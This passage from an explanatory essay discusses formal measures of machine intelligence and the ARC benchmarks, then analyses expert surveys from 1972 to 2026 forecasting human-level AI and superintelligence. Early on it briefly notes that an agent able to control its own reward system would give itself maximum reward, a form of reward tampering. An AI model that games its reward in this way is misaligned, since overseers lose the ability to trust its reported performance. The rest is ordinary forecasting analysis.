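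That reply shows only that the sum includes our world, or something close to it. To conclude that success in other worlds carries over to ours, one has to assume that an agent able to learn thousands of unfamiliar worlds would also learn this one. The assumption is plausible for an agent with plenty of time, but less so for one that must perform well from the first day.

Another objection is that the measure relies on rewards from the environment, but the real world doesn't issue rewards, and people's goals seem to come from inside them. Legg and Hutter agree that a more accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that issues rewards based on the state of the world. They include the goal system in the environment for convenience. They don't want the agent to control the goal system, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward,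 much as a person might take drugs.

The score can still misjudge an agent with its own goals. Leike and Hutter describe a variant of AIXI that tries to minimize its reward. It needs as much foresight as AIXI but gets the lowest possible score. A person who found the rewards boring would also score badly. Animal researchers face a similar difficulty, since a rat may fail a test because it has not worked out what earns the food.

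Another objection is that "ability to achieve goals" seems to include strength, money and charm. The formal version avoids most of this problem because every agent faces the same environments with the same available actions, so strength and money count as part of the environment. Charm is harder to classify because it may depend on what the agent chooses to say.

Choosing a reference machine that resembles reality would make the score more relevant. Legg and Veness suggest that a moderately complex machine might have three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. A more complex one could make each challenge as likely in the test as in real life. They used BF because these more realistic machines are much harder to develop.

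A more drastic option is to restrict the sum to tasks that people care about. If people did not care about the simplest of the three toy environments and cared equally about the other two, B would average 0.80 and A 0.15, whichever reference machine was used. A fixed list of tasks with openly chosen weights removes the score's dependence on the reference machine and lets testers calculate it. But somebody must choose the tasks and weights, which brings back the human standard that the measure was designed to avoid. Developers could also train a system on the list, so a high score might no longer indicate general ability.

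### Skill and the efficiency of learning

The formula depends only on what an agent does, so a table listing AIXI's best action for every possible history over a long enough period would score almost as high as AIXI without working anything out. Legg and Hutter accept this and deliberately left efficiency out of their definition. They add that learning quickly still raises the score, because a slow learner misses early rewards.

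François Chollet thinks that this confuses intelligence with its product. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A simplified version of his formula, for a single task, is:

intelligence = value of the task × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is difficult when the final test differs greatly from the situations the system practised on. An overall score averages the results over a chosen range of tasks. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.6. The first has 1 unit of relevant knowledge built in and needs 2 units of practice, so it scores 0.2. The second needs only 1 unit of practice but starts with 5 units of knowledge, so it scores 0.1. The giant table would score close to zero because its prior knowledge is enormous.

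The earlier objections also apply to this idea, which Goldfeder and colleagues borrowed for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) notes that Chollet bases the formal version on algorithmic information theory, which measures knowledge and difficulty by the lengths of programs. Those lengths depend on a reference machine and can't be computed in general. The paper also accepts learning efficiency as one sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all there is to intelligence.

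Chollet therefore also proposed a practical test, ARC, made of coloured-grid puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve from memory. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a system infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. The third version, launched in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by the number of moves a system needs to solve a game it has never seen. A system beats the test if, on average over a private set of games, it needs no more moves than people do.

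AI has improved quickly at these tests. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry in this year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%. The entries had to run offline on limited hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for the ARC-AGI-3 games, using a compressed open model on a single graphics card. It learns during a game, without changing the model, by testing guesses about the rules and recording which ones it has confirmed or ruled out.

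Results for the largest models depend heavily on the software around them. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. According to EconoTimes (2026), the same model reached 99.9% with an adapter for its provider. Faisal reports 100% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in a similar special setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI model tripled its score when engineers let it retain its past reasoning and compress long histories. Testers therefore have to decide whether the memory software counts as part of the system before they compare how efficiently two systems learn.

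The tests also capture only part of Chollet's definition. *ARC-AGI-3* uses moves as a stand-in for every other resource, so a model can compute a great deal between moves without lowering its score. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% cost $26,000. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on the ARC tests could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Prior knowledge is harder still to account for, because outsiders rarely know how many similar puzzles were in a model's training data.

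*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure a talent for one type of puzzle instead of general intelligence. One piece of evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol at first did poorly on the games, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. The change of settings suggests that part of the gap came from the test software. But even a perfect score would show only that a model learns these games about as efficiently as people do.

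### An order without a threshold

For a fixed reference machine, the Legg-Hutter score ranks every possible agent, from one that fails on purpose up to AIXI. This gives "more intelligent than" an exact meaning, even for machines that have nothing in common with people. Calling an agent "superintelligent" also requires a threshold on that scale, which the ranking alone does not provide.

No single score can serve as the threshold on every machine. If the threshold were 0.3, A and B in the toy example would both fall short on the first machine and both qualify on the second. Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which an agent's score depends almost entirely on its first action, so that no agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999. A threshold of 0.5 on that machine would separate agents only by their first action.

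The natural alternative is to measure a person's score and require a machine to exceed it by some margin. Legg and Veness describe an experiment in which people did no better than a simple form of Q-learning, a method from 1989, when both were tested in the same small artificial environments. They suspect that the random patterns in those environments suited the algorithm. If the full measure gave a similar result, a program that can't read or hold a conversation would count as human-level, and a machine could score higher than people while being much worse at the things they care about.

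## The 2012–2013 survey that gave the window of 2040 to 2050

AIXI theory can't be used to predict a date, so people who want one have often asked experts. The window of 2040 to 2050 comes from a questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom, both then at the University of Oxford, sent out in 2012 and 2013. Their chapter about it appeared in 2016. Although a copy went up on the preprint server arXiv in August 2025, the respondents gave their answers years before the first large language models.

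### Four groups and four questions

Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies. The groups were people at a 2011 meeting on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI), people at 2012 meetings on AGI and its impacts (AGI), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN), and the 100 most cited AI researchers (TOP100). The PT-AI conference website lists the median year by which each group saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

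| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The survey defined HLMI as a machine that could do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. Taken literally, this is a low bar for skilled work, since a typical human can't perform surgery at all. Respondents probably had a typical surgeon in mind, but the definition doesn't specify this. Nor does it limit what the machine may cost to run.

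Respondents also chose the research approaches they thought would contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 47.9%. Smaller shares chose artificial neural networks (39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%) and large-scale datasets (35.5%), all of which today's leading models depend on.

The remaining questions were about superintelligence and the effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on humanity. On average, respondents gave a 31% chance that the long-run effect would be bad or extremely bad. The two conference audiences put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18% and 24% on average, compared with 6% for the Greek association and 8% for the most cited researchers.

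### What the window measures

The window runs from the earliest group median, 2040, to the latest, 2050. It shows how much the medians differed between groups, not the range of years in which the experts expected HLMI to arrive.

The respondents' uncertainty was much wider than the 2040 to 2050 window. Their overall medians run from a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022 to a 90% chance by 2075, a span of 53 years. If the probability rises in a straight line from 50% in 2040 to 90% in 2075, someone who held the median views would give HLMI only about an 11% chance of first appearing between 2040 and 2050.

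Individual answers also varied far more than the group medians did. The years respondents gave for a 50% chance had a standard deviation of 153 years. A few people named very distant dates, which raised the mean to 2081, four decades after the median.

The overall median of 2040 depends on who happened to reply. The AGI audience sent 42% of the replies, two and a half times as many as the most cited researchers. Averaging the four groups' medians, which gives each group equal weight, moves the date to 2047. The better figure for the opinion of leading AI researchers at the time is 2050, though it rests on 29 people.

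### Superintelligence about two decades later

Müller and Bostrom separately asked how likely superintelligence was to follow HLMI within certain periods. They defined it as machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of any human in most professions", which resembles Bostrom's own definition and is a much lower standard than outperforming a whole research field. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

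Nobody had to name a year for superintelligence, but the answers imply one. Let p₂ and p₃₀ be the percentages for two and thirty years. If the probability rises in a straight line between them, it reaches 50% after this many years:

lag = 2 + 28 × (50 − p₂) ÷ (p₃₀ − p₂)

For all respondents, this gives 2 + 28 × 40/65, or about 19 years. Adding 19 to 2040 gives 2059.

| Group | HLMI, 50% chance | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Lag | Implied date |
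|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 15 years | 2055 |
| PT-AI | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 24 years | 2072 |
| EETN | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 27 years | 2077 |
| TOP100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 30 years | 2080 |
| All | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 19 years | 2059 |

On this calculation, no group's date for superintelligence falls before 2050. The survey's dates of 2040 to 2050 are for HLMI, so it is a mistake to cite them for superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. That is true of the whole sample, but the most cited researchers gave it only a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years of HLMI.

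The implied dates are rough because the straight line is a guess, and a different curve gives different dates. If superintelligence instead has the same chance of arriving in each year after the second, provided it hasn't arrived already, the overall lag shrinks to about 15 years and the overall date falls to 2055. The AGI group's date falls to 2049, just inside the window, while the other three groups' dates move by about two years or less.

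A bigger problem is that adding two medians doesn't always give the median of the sum. Suppose HLMI is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2040 or 2080, and the lag is equally likely to be 2, 19 or 60 years. The two medians add up to 2059. But if the lag is independent of the arrival date, there are nine equally likely combinations, and the median date for superintelligence is 2082. The median is 2059 if early arrival always goes with a short lag and late arrival with a long one. Müller and Bostrom put the raw answers online, so a researcher could at least compare each respondent's answers about the arrival date and the lag.

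A poll that asked directly about superintelligence also gave later dates. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 6 of 80 fellows of the main American AI association expected it within 25 years, 54 expected it later, and 20 never expected it.

### Who replied, and how they read the questions

People who think human-level AI is a confused idea have little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference, refused to answer, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom printed his reply as typical of this attitude.

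The AGI group had the highest response rate and gave the earliest dates for a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives two reasons to expect optimism from such people: those who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. But this group also knows the most about attempts to build AGI. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one respondent, J. Mark Bishop, similarly suspected "an over-optimistic bias" unless the sample drew widely on engineers who work in AI.

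Müller and Bostrom told the 100 most cited researchers that the results would reflect researchers' views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", but 71 of them didn't reply. They also said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*. Mentioning the book may have attracted people who already took the subject seriously and put off those who didn't.

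To find out what the majority who hadn't replied thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by email. Three answered. The one from PT-AI gave a later 50% year than that group's median, and the two from TOP100 gave earlier years than theirs. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but admitted that the sample was too small to judge with confidence. The 25 who still didn't reply may have been the most sceptical.

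Leaving out the "never" answers also makes the median dates earlier. It barely affects the 50% year, for which only 7 people (4.1%) answered "never", but for the 90% year 28 people (16.5%) did. Counting those 28 answers as later than every named year would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the named years, which is probably later than 2075.

The "never" count may leave out some sceptics. When asked about research approaches, nearly 18% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", four times as many as answered "never" for the 50% year. Some of them may have named a distant year or left the date blank.

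Several respondents objected to the questions. Rolf Pfeifer commented that new professions keep appearing, so the list will have changed completely by the time HLMI arrives, if it does. An anonymous respondent asked whether a machine programmed for one profession would count, or only one that could learn any profession as people do. The same person noted that "most professions" is easier to reach if "scientist" counts as one profession rather than hundreds. Bishop thought machines might match people in several separate professions but never in most of them at once, so he had to answer "never" when asked for dates. Two people with the same expectations about machines could therefore have given very different years.

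Tom Ziemke objected to the superintelligence question in particular, because respondents who doubt that HLMI is possible had to assume that it exists. A 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI is hard to interpret when it comes from someone who doesn't expect HLMI.

Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions. Bostrom himself disagreed with the medians. In 2016, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, quoted him as thinking that the medians put too little probability on later dates. He therefore thought that experts were too confident of an arrival by about 2075.

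### Polls from 1972 to 2011

Earlier polls give some idea of how far the answer depends on the audience and the wording.

| Year of poll | Respondents | Milestone | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Intelligence at adult human level | 2022 | 50 |
| 2006 | People at the AI@50 conference | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 | More than 50 |
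| 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Passing the Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | Replacing people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's 170 | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | 2040 | 27 or 28 |

The oldest of these appears in Michie (1973), *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, and that he could only record subjective opinion. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the computer scientists he surveyed split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. The middle answer meant 2022, which was only a few years off if one accepts the argument in *Nature* that frontier models already count as AGI.

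The 2006 poll had the most demanding wording and one of the longest predicted timelines. AI Impacts describes its respondents as a mix of academics interested in AI, including several dozen graduate students and postdocs, so they were not as strongly skewed towards AGI enthusiasts as those in some later polls. Because both the audience and the question differed, it is impossible to tell which explains the later date.

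AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* shows how much the predicted date depends on the milestone, even within one audience. Respondents at the 2009 conference gave median dates of 2030 for passing third grade (the school year for children of about eight), 2040 for passing the Turing test, and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. (The medians for third grade and the Nobel Prize are in Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), *Machine Intelligence Survey*.) Respondents thought that even $100 billion of extra funding would change the dates by only a few years. Three years later, a similar audience in Müller and Bostrom's AGI group also gave 2040, but for a different milestone. Expectations may have been stable, or respondents may have favoured 2040 because it is a round number.

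In Sandberg and Bostrom's January 2011 poll, the median year for a 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2150, compared with 2075 in the later survey. The 2011 poll's stricter definition, which required scientific creativity, common sense and social skills, probably explains part of the difference. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking their results with "a large grain of salt" because the sample was small and self-selected.

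They also asked about IBM's Watson computer a month before it played two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The median respondent gave it a 64.5% chance of winning, and it won. Favoring the winner of one contest a month ahead is very little evidence that anyone can forecast the middle of the century.

### Is human-level AI always 25 years away?

Sceptics often joke that human-level AI is always about 25 years away. If forecasters did always name a date that far ahead, the answer "2040" would depend more on the year of the survey than on the prospects for AI.

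The best-known evidence comes from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They analysed 95 predictions made since 1950 and reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They called this "weak evidence" of a preference for that interval. A popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too far off for a wrong prediction to embarrass them during their career.

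They also tested a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data gave the theory little support.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like 15 predictions that had already failed. The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) found that they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

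The comparison with failed predictions has a different weakness. By 2012, a prediction could have failed only if its date had passed. Someone who said in 1970 that AI was 60 years away couldn't yet be wrong, so the list of failures was bound to favour short-range predictions.

The predictions still clustered after the correction, but the clustering varied by group. In Armstrong's recount, which Grace published, 36% of all predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among AGI researchers and 27% among other AI researchers, 23% of whom expected to wait more than 75 years.

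AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* provides another test, using a cleaned version of the same collection with 65 predictions. It found a correlation of only 0.13 between the year a prediction was made and the number of years until its predicted date. Later forecasters therefore expected to wait about as long as earlier ones, which fits the joke. If forecasters had been predicting a fixed year such as 2040, the wait would have fallen from 50 years in 1990 to 30 years in 2010. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which leaves little time for a trend to appear.

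The polls fit it less well. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the computer scientists surveyed in 1972 gave a median of 50 years, longer than in almost every later survey. They seem to have had only about five options, so some who would have said 35 years may have rounded up to 50, but they clearly didn't all say 25. The six earliest predictions in the AI Impacts collection, all from before 1980, were shorter than its median of 30 years. But these were public statements, which people are more likely to make when their predictions are exciting. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys tended to give dates roughly a decade later.

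Müller and Bostrom's overall median was 27 or 28 years ahead, close enough to the supposed cluster of predictions to arouse suspicion. The most cited researchers predicted a date 37 or 38 years ahead, well outside the cluster. The suspicion therefore applies most to the AGI audience, whose colleagues were the most inclined to predict AI within 10 to 25 years, and whose replies did the most to bring the overall median down to 2040.

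## Later surveys of researchers and other experts

Müller and Bostrom's overall date depended heavily on answers from people who had chosen to attend a meeting about AGI. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and a changing team of colleagues instead surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, whatever their interest in AGI. The questions were nearly identical each time, so the answers can be compared across years.

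### Three surveys, 2016 to 2023

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, and Grace and colleagues report the other two.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

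In this series, HLMI means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Müller and Bostrom's definition covered only most professions. The 2016 team chose the harder definition, noting that easier ones should produce earlier dates, other things being equal. The 2023 date of 2047 implies faster progress than the 2050 that the most cited researchers had given a decade before, because it refers to a much more demanding event.

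The 50% year hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then jumped 13 years closer in the fourteen months between the second and third surveys, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. A change in the sample doesn't seem to explain the jump. The 2022 survey went only to authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey added four more venues, but its respondents from the original two held much the same views as the other respondents.

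Expectations for nearer milestones changed much less. Both surveys covered 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good school essay, and the expected dates for these became earlier by an average of one year, although eleven moved later. The contrast suggests that respondents didn't base their HLMI date on estimates for the individual steps, even though a date only a few years away has less room to move.

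The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the 2023 results in October 2025, but the respondents answered in October 2023, so they had not seen the systems released from 2024 to 2026. A survey of over 1,000 researchers followed in December 2024. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that this survey's median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous challenges in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

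### How thousands of answers become one year

Each person who answered the HLMI question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. Used this way, a gamma distribution is a curve that starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers control how soon and how steeply it climbs. Such a curve usually can't match all three answers exactly, so they chose the one with the smallest total squared error. The combined date is the year in which the average of these curves (1,714 of them in 2023) reaches 50%.

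Suppose one respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance within 10 years, another gives it a 50% chance within 100, and each thinks the chance of arrival stays the same every year until it happens. The chance of HLMI within 26 years is then 83.5% for the first respondent and 16.5% for the second, which averages to 50%. The combined forecast therefore reaches 50% at 26 years, although the midpoint of the two answers is 55.

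Very distant answers therefore distort the result less than they would distort an average of years. The method can also include answers of "never", which Müller and Bostrom left out of their figures. In 2023, the team recorded "never" as 100 million years, which in practice keeps that person's curve at zero. If one respondent in ten says "never", the other nine must average about 56% for the combined curve to reach 50%.

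A gamma curve may not fit some people's beliefs, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. For example, none can exactly represent the view that there is a 30% chance HLMI will never exist.

### The same event, 69 years apart

Respondents put the full automation of labour (FAOL) 75 years after HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years after in 2022 and 69 years after in 2023. Yet FAOL ought to arrive no later than HLMI, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job.

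In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and a different 774 answered the FAOL question. The team assigned them at random, so the gap must come mainly from the questions. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the job hardest to automate may well give a later date than someone who has read only the words "every task".

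The FAOL question did not ask respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted, but this omission could explain a gap of 69 years only if they thought a serious disruption very likely.

The 2016 answers contain a similar contradiction. The sample as a whole expected machines to outperform people at every task, which must include AI research, within 45 years. Yet respondents who had studied in Europe expected AI research to be automated in about 80 years, those who had studied in Asia in 109, and those who had studied in North America in 124. Researchers may find it hard to imagine a machine doing work they know so well, or they may not have thought carefully about what "every task" covers.

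Press reports usually quote 2047 and leave out 2116. Neither year is a better measure of what researchers believe. Averaging the two groups' curves would put the 50% year somewhere between the two, depending on how much weight each group received.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also asked the question in two forms. They gave half the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. They gave the other half three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and asked how likely HLMI was within each. Someone with a settled view would give the same forecast in either form.

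Respondents' forecasts depended on how the question was asked. In 2023, those asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a figure of 17 years, or 2040, while the answers of those asked for the probability by given years reached 50% after 34 years, or 2057. In 2022 the figures were 29 and 46 years. Psychologists had already found the same effect in other forecasts, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports no clear guidance on which form is more accurate, and so combines the two.

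The published date of 2047 thus combines one group's date at the start of the 2040 to 2050 window with another's after its end. Müller and Bostrom asked for years, so their 2040 is most comparable with the 2023 figure from the group that was also asked for years, which is 2040 too. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since the two surveys used different definitions and combined answers differently.

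A larger sample can't remove effects like these, because averaging thousands of answers cancels errors that point in different directions but not an error that the wording causes in every answer. The confidence interval around the average forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 only because more people had replied, and individual predictions were still far apart.

The series is better evidence that researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner than it is for any particular year. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37. Another question allows a rough check on the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level ability since they began working in it. If an area had covered 24% of the distance in 6 years, it would need another 19 years at the same speed, and 19 years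 was also the median result. This is close to the 24 years that people gave when asked directly about HLMI, and far from the 93 they gave for FAOL. The calculation ignores any acceleration, though 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. It also covers one area of AI at a time, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the median.

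Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. They still think researchers' familiarity with the technology makes their guesses useful, alongside trends, economic models and other evidence.

### What researchers expected after HLMI

Like Müller and Bostrom's survey, all three surveys asked how soon superintelligence would follow HLMI, rather than the year in which it would arrive. The wording, given in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), describes machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", with a note in brackets that this means vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A machine no more skilled than the best people could therefore qualify if it cost a thousandth as much, although it would not meet any definition of superintelligence that requires it to be more capable than people.

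| Survey | Vastly better machines within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 10% | 60% |

These are median answers. If the probability rises in a straight line between the two points, it reaches 50% about 24 years after HLMI in the 2023 figures. Adding this to 2047 gives 2071, though the sum of two medians is only a rough guide. The same calculation with the 2016 figures gives 2091. Only 282 people answered the question in 2023, about a tenth of the sample.

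Other respondents estimated the chance that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up technological progress in general, for example tenfold. The median estimate was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. The middle half of the 2016 estimates for the two-year period ranged from 5% to 50%.

A third group read the argument that an intelligence explosion could occur if AI systems do nearly all research and development, because the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of the 299 people who answered in 2023, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% thought the chance about even, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median answer was just barely "about even". Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an explosion but took the possibility seriously.

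Those who do expect rapid feedback predict much earlier dates. In 2026, forecasters at Sentinel, a team that estimates the chances of major world events, directly estimated when superintelligence would arrive, defining it as an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Their estimates ran from 2028 to 2050, and the median of their individual medians was 2039. The forecast assumes no catastrophe and no slowdown imposed by governments or chosen by developers. A reader suggested a more concrete definition, such as the AI Futures Project's, to make it easier to tell whether the forecast had come true.

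### A panel that answers every month

Each of Grace's surveys reached mostly new people, who had to answer quickly. The 2016 questionnaire took about 12 minutes. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to question the same people repeatedly over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them. They include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote explanations for their forecasts.

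Members of the public and "superforecasters" answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Their record is mainly of forecasting geopolitical events over much shorter periods than AGI forecasts cover.

The panel gave dates for AGI in its eighth survey, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This is easier than HLMI in most respects, because the machine doesn't need a robot body, may fail at some tasks and can be more expensive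 than a person. (A footnote describes the standard as top human performance, which would be harder to meet.)

The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than the dates without that assumption. Multiplying by the 80% chance of arrival this century lowers the conditional 25%, 50% and 75% to 20%, 40% and 60%. Linear interpolation between the last two gives a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057 or 2058. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two parts of the question may have come from different people. Even so, "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what the panel said.

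The experts' forecasts also depend on opinion, because the question was when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. This wording avoids the need for a test that nobody has built. But a cautious panel might not agree until years after a machine had met the definition, or might agree too early after an impressive demonstration.

This way of settling questions had already caused trouble in an earlier survey, which asked experts to predict what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Murphy and colleagues reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of a rapid scenario. But an expected share of votes is not a probability, because a forecaster could be almost certain that progress would be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After critics pointed this out, the Forecasting Research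 Institute revised both the report and *Introducing LEAP*.

A standing panel allows the same people's forecasts to be compared over time, so a change can't come from a difference in who replied. In 2025 and again nine months later, in 2026, panel members estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the averages rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

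The panel's surveys since then have covered other subjects. The ninth, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was about catastrophes and cybercrime. The tenth, in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about benefits such as longer lives.

### Fifty-nine safety leaders, and the effect of who replies

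The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed its attendees in February 2026. Fifty-nine people, mostly leaders in AI safety and related fields, agreed to share their answers. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers.

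The median year for a 50% chance was 2033, and half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Nobody named a year after 2045. The median year for a 25% chance, which 48 people estimated, was 2030.

| Group | When asked | Event | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | FAOL | 2116 |
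| Safety leaders at the summit | February 2026 | Over 90% of roles automatable | 2033 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI for non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI for non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |

The 17-year gap between the safety leaders' and the LEAP experts' forecasts seems to come mostly from who was asked. The two groups answered within three months of each other, so new developments explain little of it. The definitions also probably explain little of it. The summit's definition requires AGI to do physical jobs as well, and to be cheaper than people. Several attendees said they had chosen later years for this reason, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

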